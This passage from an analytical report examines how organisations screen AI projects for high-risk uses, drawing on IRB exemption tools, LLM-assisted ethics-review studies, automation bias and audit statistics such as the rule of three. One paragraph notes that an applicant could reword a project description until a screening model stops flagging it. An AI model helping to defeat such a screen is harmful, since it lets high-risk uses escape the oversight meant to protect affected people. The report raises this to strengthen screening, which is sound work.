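Models can sometimes identify problems despite reassurance of this kind. In *EthicAlly*, Grohmann (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 review 25 fictional social-science proposals, each written by ChatGPT-4o around a particular ethical problem. In one, a surgeon wanted to interview patients on his own ward. The proposal included assurances that taking part was voluntary and would not affect anyone's care. The model still flagged the surgeon's double role as a fundamental flaw, because patients who depend on him for treatment may not feel free to refuse.

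Claude found the planted problem in 24 of the 25 proposals. It initially saw nothing wrong with the other, a scheme offering homeless people incentives to join the labour market, and Grohmann concedes that many human reviewers would have agreed. With so few proposals, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. The test also can't show how often the model would raise a false alarm, because every proposal contained a problem and a tool that objected to everything would have scored 25 out of 25. Grohmann also notes that AI-written proposals may lack the errors and complexity of real ones.

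No published study appears to have had a language model sort protocols into exempt, expedited and full-board review and compared the results with an IRB's decisions. Researchers have tested models on related tasks:

- **Extracting facts.** Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, had GPT-4 and GPT-4o summarise Japanese clinical research documents, with ten runs for each kind of information. Both were fully accurate on study design and on risks and benefits. On objectives and background, GPT-4o was fully accurate in 80% of runs and GPT-4 in 30%. One person checked the answers against the documents.
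- **Checking information sheets.** *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* put 32 standard queries about six clinical trial applications to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot, using the UK Health Research Authority's standards. Two reviewers who didn't know which model had written each answer found Claude the most accurate.
- **Finding restrictions.** In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, GPT-4.1 looked for limits on how researchers may reuse patients' data. Its accuracy averaged about 82% across the different kinds of information, judged by experts who were also co-authors.

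An average accuracy of 82% could hide many missed restrictions, for the same reason that percent agreement hides missed high-risk uses. Models may also be weaker on the issues that matter most in screening. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) reports, in a table of earlier studies, that models could identify ethical issues in case studies but did less well on placebo use, risks to participants and how to reduce those risks.

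All these models are more than a year old, and developers have since released much better ones. Newer models would still need testing against real reviewers' decisions, on a mix of projects that includes harmless ones.

In June 2025, the IRB at Appalachian State University launched a tool that gives applicants feedback on their draft applications, including whether a study might qualify for exemption, according to the university. The exemption wizard did much the same thing, but nobody appears to have published how often the new tool is right. Many other tools seem poorly suited to the job. In a preliminary review of 42 chatbots for IRB applications, cited in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, only five could describe an IRB's role, the research it reviews and the usual consent requirements.

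### Letting the model ask the questions

A language model could overcome the problem of vague descriptions by asking questions. If the sales manager types "productivity aid", it can ask what the software produces, and then what recruiters do with the list. A fixed form can include the first question but can't follow up on an evasive answer. The University of Virginia's *Large Language Models for IRB Protocol Generation* describes a chatbot of this kind that helps people work through the questions in an IRB protocol. Researchers at the university are developing it with the research protections office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. No one has yet tested whether such conversations lead to fewer missed cases.

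Questions put to the model probably need to be specific. Grohmann reports that models in earlier studies sometimes overlooked crucial ethical issues but generally addressed them when asked a pointed follow-up question. Fukataki and colleagues found that, with a standard prompt, GPT-4o listed anywhere from three to eight benefits of the same study. When the prompt specified where to look, what to extract and how to present it, the model listed the same two every time.

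Drafting the answers is riskier, because a model can turn a vague remark into a confident paragraph. Some IRBs already receive protocols that appear to be AI-written. In *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025), IRB chair Thomas Harter says his board now sometimes has to ask who wrote a submission because it doesn't sound right or accurate. Ohio University's *Guidance on Use of AI for the IRB Submission Process* lets researchers use AI for their answers but recommends verifying the output first. But a sales manager who wants her software this week may not check a draft closely, especially if it makes the software sound harmless.

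One safeguard is to make the model quote the passages behind each judgement and mark exactly where they appear, as the *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) does for literature reviews. An intake tool could attach the sales manager's own words, or a line from the vendor's manual, to every answer it drafts. If the tool has nothing to quote, the answer should be "not sure". The lawyer could then see which facts came from a person and which the model had filled in.

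### Adding escalations or clearing cases

A model's effect on misses depends heavily on how its answer is used. Suppose the invented company's screeners catch six of the 10 high-risk projects and raise 10 false alarms, as before. The company then adds a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% (also invented), whose errors are independent of the screeners' errors.

| Arrangement | Misses (of 10) | False alarms (of 190) | Forms the screeners read |
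|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners alone | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| Model alone | 2 | 19 | 0 |
| Model can only add escalations | 0.8 | 28 | 200 |
| Model clears first, screeners read the rest | 5.2 | 1 | 27 |

In the last row, the company misses more high-risk uses after adding a model, even though the model is better than its screeners at spotting them. A project now reaches the lawyer only if both the model and a screener escalate it, so either can cause a miss. If the model can only add escalations, a high-risk use is missed only when both fail to spot it.

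Letting the model clear forms before the screeners see them saves the screeners about 14 hours, at five minutes a form, and saves the lawyer about 41 because she gets 10 fewer files. But it also leads to 1.2 extra misses, which amount to 480 hours at the earlier figure of 400 hours per miss. Letting the model add escalations instead means about 21 more reviews, which take 85 hours, and prevents misses that amount to 1,280 hours. That gain would be smaller if the model and the screeners both missed uses described as a "productivity aid", as could happen with any second screener who works from the same form.

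Literature reviewers already let models reject papers, because they may have thousands to sort. *PARIS* (2026) reports that 18 models tested on three reviews cut one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%, but that the results depended strongly on how the reviewers had worded their criteria. To limit missed papers, the *TiAb Review Plugin* tells the model to include a paper when in doubt, and a person then confirms the cut-off. For the same reason, *SciLitBench* (2026) argues for choosing models by recall.

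*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends running the model several times, accepting its decision only if every run agrees, and sending the rest to a person. This catches answers that vary by chance, but a model that takes "productivity aid" at face value may do so every time. The paper's advice to avoid model screening when most records lack abstracts is more useful here. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't clear a project whose form omits what the software produces.

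*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) has reviewers set a limit in advance on how much evidence the model may lose, test it on a random sample, and return to human review if it exceeds that limit. A company would struggle to do this with its own projects because a random sample of 100 would contain only about five high-risk ones. A model that caught all five could still miss 40% of high-risk projects overall.

### What happens to the human check?

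A company might let the model clear projects but have a screener confirm each answer. That only helps if the screener is willing to disagree with the model. Experiments in other fields, including medical imaging, have found that people accept a computer's suggestions too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Nobody appears to have tested for it in screeners who see a model's "not high-risk" answer, and Grohmann notes that there is very little empirical research on such concerns in research ethics either.

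The compliance experts in *ExploreGen* and the appliedAI Institute's reviewers saw the model's labels before judging and mostly accepted them, which is consistent with automation bias. But neither study had a comparison group that judged without the labels, so the reviewers may have accepted them because they were correct.

A screener who defers to the model can still miss fewer high-risk projects than she would without it. Suppose she sees the model's answer first and always accepts a "not high-risk". The company then misses two high-risk projects a year, the same as with the model alone. It would miss 0.8 if she judged independently and four if she had no help. But if the model caught only half of the high-risk projects, always accepting its clearances would mean five misses, one more than without the model. A model that does well on clearly written cases could easily be that poor on flattering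 descriptions.

The simplest protection is to have the screener record her own answer before she sees the model's, though she may still read less carefully if she knows a model will check every form after her. Hiding the clearances and showing her only the warnings isn't enough, because she would soon learn that no warning means the model found nothing.

The company also can't control how applicants prepare their forms. Northeastern's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* gives researchers a prompt that has Claude review their documents before submission, which should help honest applicants find gaps. The sales manager could use the same method to reword the description of her software until a model stops flagging it. If the company's screening model is similar, it will probably clear the final version too.

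## How can an organisation find out what its screen misses?

If a company's lawyer sees only the projects that screeners escalate, the company can't calculate the screen's sensitivity (the share of high-risk projects it catches), because any high-risk projects it missed are among those the screeners cleared. An expert has to check at least some of the cleared projects. Published results from such checks are rare, even from universities that let researchers exempt their own studies, so the case for most of the methods rests on arithmetic.

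In the 200-project example, a company using the relaxed screen would have these records at the end of the year:

| | High-risk | Not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 14 | 27 | 41 |
| Cleared | ? | ? | 159 |

Sensitivity is 14 / (14 + misses), but the records don't include the number of misses. Sensitivity would be 100% if there were none, 70% if there were six (the true number in the example), and 41% if there were 20.

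An organisation will discover some misses by accident, perhaps because a rejected applicant complains, but counting only those makes the screen look far better than it is. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, use an invented cancer screening programme to show how large the error can be. A scan finds something abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

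Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 biopsies after a normal scan represent 400 patients, so the five missed cancers scale up to about 50. The 75 biopsies after an abnormal scan represent 100 patients, so the 50 confirmed cancers scale up to about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / (67 + 50), or 57%.

A company whose lawyer reviews every escalated project needs to scale up only the misses:

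sensitivity = *H* / (*H* + *M* × *C* / *A*)

Here *H* is the number of high-risk uses among the escalated projects, *C* is the number of cleared projects, *A* is the number of those the lawyer audits, and *M* is the number of misses she finds.

### Reviewing everything for a while

The lawyer could review every project during a trial period, whatever the screener decided. This would show which high-risk uses the screener missed, to the extent that the lawyer's own judgement is right. At four hours per project, a full year of reviews would take 800 hours.

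Even that is weak evidence about next year. Catching 14 of 20 high-risk uses is consistent with a long-run sensitivity from about 46% to 88%, and a three-month trial would include only about five such uses. Screeners may also escalate more when they know a lawyer is checking them, so it would be better not to tell them which months she has chosen.

### What a clean audit shows

Auditing a random sample of cleared projects takes less work. Hall and colleagues did something similar when they checked IRB decisions and found that 10 of 60 exempt protocols needed review. Suppose the lawyer audits 30 of the 159 cleared projects and finds no misses.

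If a share *m* of cleared projects are misses, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones include none is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share still reasonably consistent with an audit that finds no misses, roughly 3/*n*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained this "rule of three" to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no major blood vessel injuries. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

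With 30 clean audits, the limit is about 10%, or up to 15 of the 159 projects. If there were 15 misses, the screen would have caught fewer than half of the year's high-risk uses. A statistics note from the University of York uses a stricter convention, 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the limit to about 12%.

The rule of three assumes the cleared pile is infinitely large, but this one has only 159 projects, and the lawyer has already read almost a fifth of them. A small-population correction calculates the chance of drawing 30 harmless projects from the actual pile. That chance is 5.8% if the pile contains 13 misses and 4.6% if it contains 14, so the limit falls from 15 to 13.

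| Audits, all clean | Most misses, rule of three | Most misses, corrected | Lowest sensitivity this allows | Chance of a clean audit if there are 6 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 13 | 52% | 28% |
| 60 | 7 | 6 | 70% | 5% |
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 88% | 0.2% |

The last column shows that more than a quarter of audits of 30 would find nothing wrong with a screen that misses six of 20 high-risk uses, so a clean audit of that size is weak evidence that the screen works. The corrected figures apply only to this year's pile. To predict how the screen will do on next year's projects, the company should use the rule of three.

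If the audit does find misses, the estimated sensitivity depends heavily on how many. Each project in a sample of 30 represents 5.3 cleared projects, so the estimate is 100% with no misses, 73% with one and 57% with two. Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published medical research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. A much larger heart study found 32 missed cases, and its estimate of 65% would have changed only to 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

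A company with 200 projects a year won't find 32 misses, but it can pool its audits over several years. If it did 30 audits a year for five years and found no misses, the limit would fall to 2%, provided that the form, the screeners and the kinds of project stayed much the same.

Audits can also save time directly by catching misses. Thirty audits would take 120 hours of the lawyer's time and find about one of the six misses on average, which would save about 450 hours at the earlier estimate of 400 hours per miss. The saving assumes that the company can still stop or change the use when she finds the miss.

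The auditor should use the vendor's documentation as well as the form, and perhaps talk to the project's owner. A second lawyer should confirm each apparent miss, because one mistaken finding adds five misses to the estimate.

### Auditing borderline cases more heavily

The lawyer can find more misses with the same number of audits by concentrating on doubtful clearances, such as those where the form was vague or the screener hesitated. Suppose 39 of the 159 cleared projects are borderline in this sense and the lawyer audits about half of them:

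| | Cleared | Audited | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 39 | 20 | 3 | 3 × 39/20 ≈ 6 |
| Plain | 120 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Without reweighting, three misses in 30 audits would give an estimate of about 16 misses in the whole pile and a sensitivity of 47%. That sensitivity is far too low, because the lawyer deliberately looked where misses were likely. Scaling up each group separately gives about six misses and a sensitivity of 70%.

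If five of the six misses are borderline, this design has about a 2% chance of finding no misses, compared with 28% for a simple random sample. But a single miss among the 10 plain projects would add 12 to the estimate, so the result can still be badly off. Skipping the plain group would still be a mistake, because a flattering description can make a high-risk use look plain.

The lawyer must also choose files at random within each group. The standard corrections that Cronin and Vickers describe assume that only the test result influenced who was checked. Here the choice can also depend on the group, because the company knows how many projects each group contains and can reweight the results accordingly. If she picks whichever files catch her eye, she may find more misses, but the company can't get a reliable estimate from them by reweighting.

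### Planted cases and purchase records

A company can also slip test cases with known answers into the screeners' ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms at a hospital. The company then knows how many of the test cases are high-risk, and can include as many of these as it likes. If screeners catch all 30 planted high-risk cases, the rule of three puts their sensitivity at 90% or more for cases of that kind.

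It is harder to know whether the planted cases resemble real projects. A lawyer who writes a case may use the Act's own words, so it would be better to reuse old forms with the names changed, especially forms for projects the screen is known to have missed. Screeners might recognise the planted cases, and planting too many would make high-risk uses seem common. Planted forms also test only the screener. To test the form's questions, the company could give staff a vendor's brochure and have them fill in the form from it.

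To find software that never had a screening form, the company has to compare its register of screened projects with purchase orders, card payments and the list of programs on its network. If it finds 20 AI tools in those records and only 14 have a form, it is screening about 70% of its tools. The true share is probably lower, because free tools leave no payment record and new features in old software may not appear as new programs.

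No published study of this kind of comparison appears to exist. *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* describes the closest example, in which another office caught some of Wisconsin's wrongly certified projects.

### How Iowa State checks its wizard

Iowa State University combines several of these methods for the studies that its exemption wizard certifies:

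1. **Written description.** After the lead researcher and the department chair sign the wizard form, the researcher has 30 days to describe the study in writing. Otherwise the university withdraws the form and the researcher has to start again.
2. **Comparison.** The university revokes the certificate if the description contradicts the form or shows that the study is ineligible. Researchers have 15 days to answer any questions from staff.
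3. **Monitoring.** The university may select a study after it has begun. The researcher fills in a questionnaire and then meets a monitor to discuss it.
4. **Recertification.** Researchers must go through the wizard again before making certain changes. If they gain outside funding or a collaborator from elsewhere, they have to submit an ordinary application.
5. **Status check.** Every three years, the researcher completes the wizard form again.

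The comparison in step 2 is the most useful for finding misses, because it covers every study and uses information that the wizard didn't have. But the university releases the certificate as soon as the description arrives, so a study may have already started when staff notice a contradiction. The researcher also provides both the answers and the description, so someone who misunderstands the study's risks may describe it in a way that matches the wrong answers.

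Monitoring has a different weakness, in that a study the wizard wrongly certified could pass if the researchers followed their plan exactly. According to Iowa State University's *Post-Approval Monitoring and Education (PAM&Ed) Program for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the university selects studies for routine monitoring mainly at random, including exempt ones, with extra attention to riskier work. The monitor's main task is to confirm that researchers are doing what they said they would do.

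The university appears to have published no results from these checks. Even its IRB gets only a brief spoken summary after routine monitoring. The comparison is also temporary, so outsiders may never learn how often the two documents conflicted.

Other universities have published little more, though the University of Iowa's *IRB Compliance Monitoring Program Annual Report 2024* (2025) does give figures. University staff monitored 136 of 4,403 open studies in 2024 and found nothing to report in 70 of them. But they monitored no exempt studies from 2020 to 2024, most recently because researchers were still getting used to a new exempt application. Most of the problems they found concerned the application and its attachments, and only one of the 200 entries in their record is about an IRB's determination.

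UC Irvine also requires a written account. In its *Protocol Narrative Exempt Self-Determination*, researchers describe the procedures in order, the identifiers they will collect and any existing relationship with participants, so that staff can review the quality of the researcher's decision. The results of these reviews appear to be unpublished. UC Merced seems to have adapted its procedure from UC Irvine's, because its *Self Exemption Determination* (2022) still contains UC Irvine's initials in several places. The Merced document describes no check on the studies that researchers exempt.

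### Screening again after a change

An audit of last year's forms won't find a tool that became high-risk after the screener cleared it. The company therefore needs to decide which changes require a new form.

UC Irvine asks for a new determination after major changes that increase risk or substantially revise the study, which leaves the researcher to judge what counts. Iowa State University's *Modifications to Exempt Research* (2024) instead names facts, such as a new group of vulnerable participants or a new member of the research team. Facts should work better for AI projects as well:

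| Change | Example | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A recruiter uses a meeting summariser to compare candidates | The user's manager |
| Data | A sales forecast starts to draw on individual employees' calls | IT, when someone connects the data |
| Users | The personnel department gets access to a tool bought for finance | IT, when it creates the accounts |
| Model or features | A vendor's update adds a score for each customer | Whoever reads the release notes |

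A new model that does the same job will seldom change a tool's legal class, because the AI Act mostly classifies systems by purpose. After an update, the owner could just confirm that the software still produces the same output for the same people, and complete the whole form only if it doesn't. Vendors update their software often, so requiring the whole form each time would give screeners too many forms to review.

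Staff won't always report a change, so the company should also ask. Young gives examples of yes-or-no questions that an IRB could email to researchers, such as whether the funding source has changed or the study has departed from its protocol. The company could similarly ask staff every few months whether anyone new is using the AI tool, and whether anyone now uses its output to judge people.

### A trial of two forms

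All these methods estimate how much one screen misses. Researchers would need to run a trial to find out whether a different form would miss less.

In the simplest design, staff at several companies open the intake page for a real project, and a computer randomly gives them the old form or the new one. Different screeners handle each form, so that what they learn from one doesn't affect how they read the other. A panel of three lawyers then judges every project, including those the screeners cleared, from the vendor's documents and a conversation with the project's owner. The panel doesn't know which form was used or what the screener decided, and each member records an answer before they discuss the case.

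*'Screening audit' as a quality assurance tool in good clinical practice* describes a similar exercise at a hospital in Seoul, where five auditors examined 462 research protocols and checked one another's findings without knowing which study each finding came from.

The main outcome would be the share of high-risk projects that each form misses, with false alarms and hours of work reported alongside. Suppose the old form has a sensitivity of 0.70 and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.90, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of high-risk projects needed for each form is roughly:

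*n* = 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.70)² ≈ 59

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. More cautious formulas give between 62 and 72 high-risk projects per form, so 120 in total is close to the minimum. If one project in 10 is high-risk, finding 120 means screening 1,200 projects, or a year's work at six companies like the one in the example. If one in 20 is high-risk, it would take 12 companies. Detecting a smaller rise, from 0.70 to 0.80, would take about 290 high-risk projects per form.

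The panel would need 14,400 hours of lawyers' time, since three lawyers would each spend four hours on each of 1,200 projects. Auditing only a third of the cleared projects would avoid much of that work, but the researchers would expect to find about six misses with the old form and two with the new one, which is too few to compare. A safer way to reduce the work would be for each lawyer to spend ten minutes on every project, 600 hours in all, and for the panel to fully study any project that at least one lawyer didn't find plainly harmless.

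The researchers could also have two people who know the same project each fill in a different form. Because each project serves as its own comparison, about 37 to 64 high-risk projects would be enough in total. The lower number applies if the old form also misses every project that the new form misses. The two people would have to work separately, and many small projects have only one person who knows what the software does.
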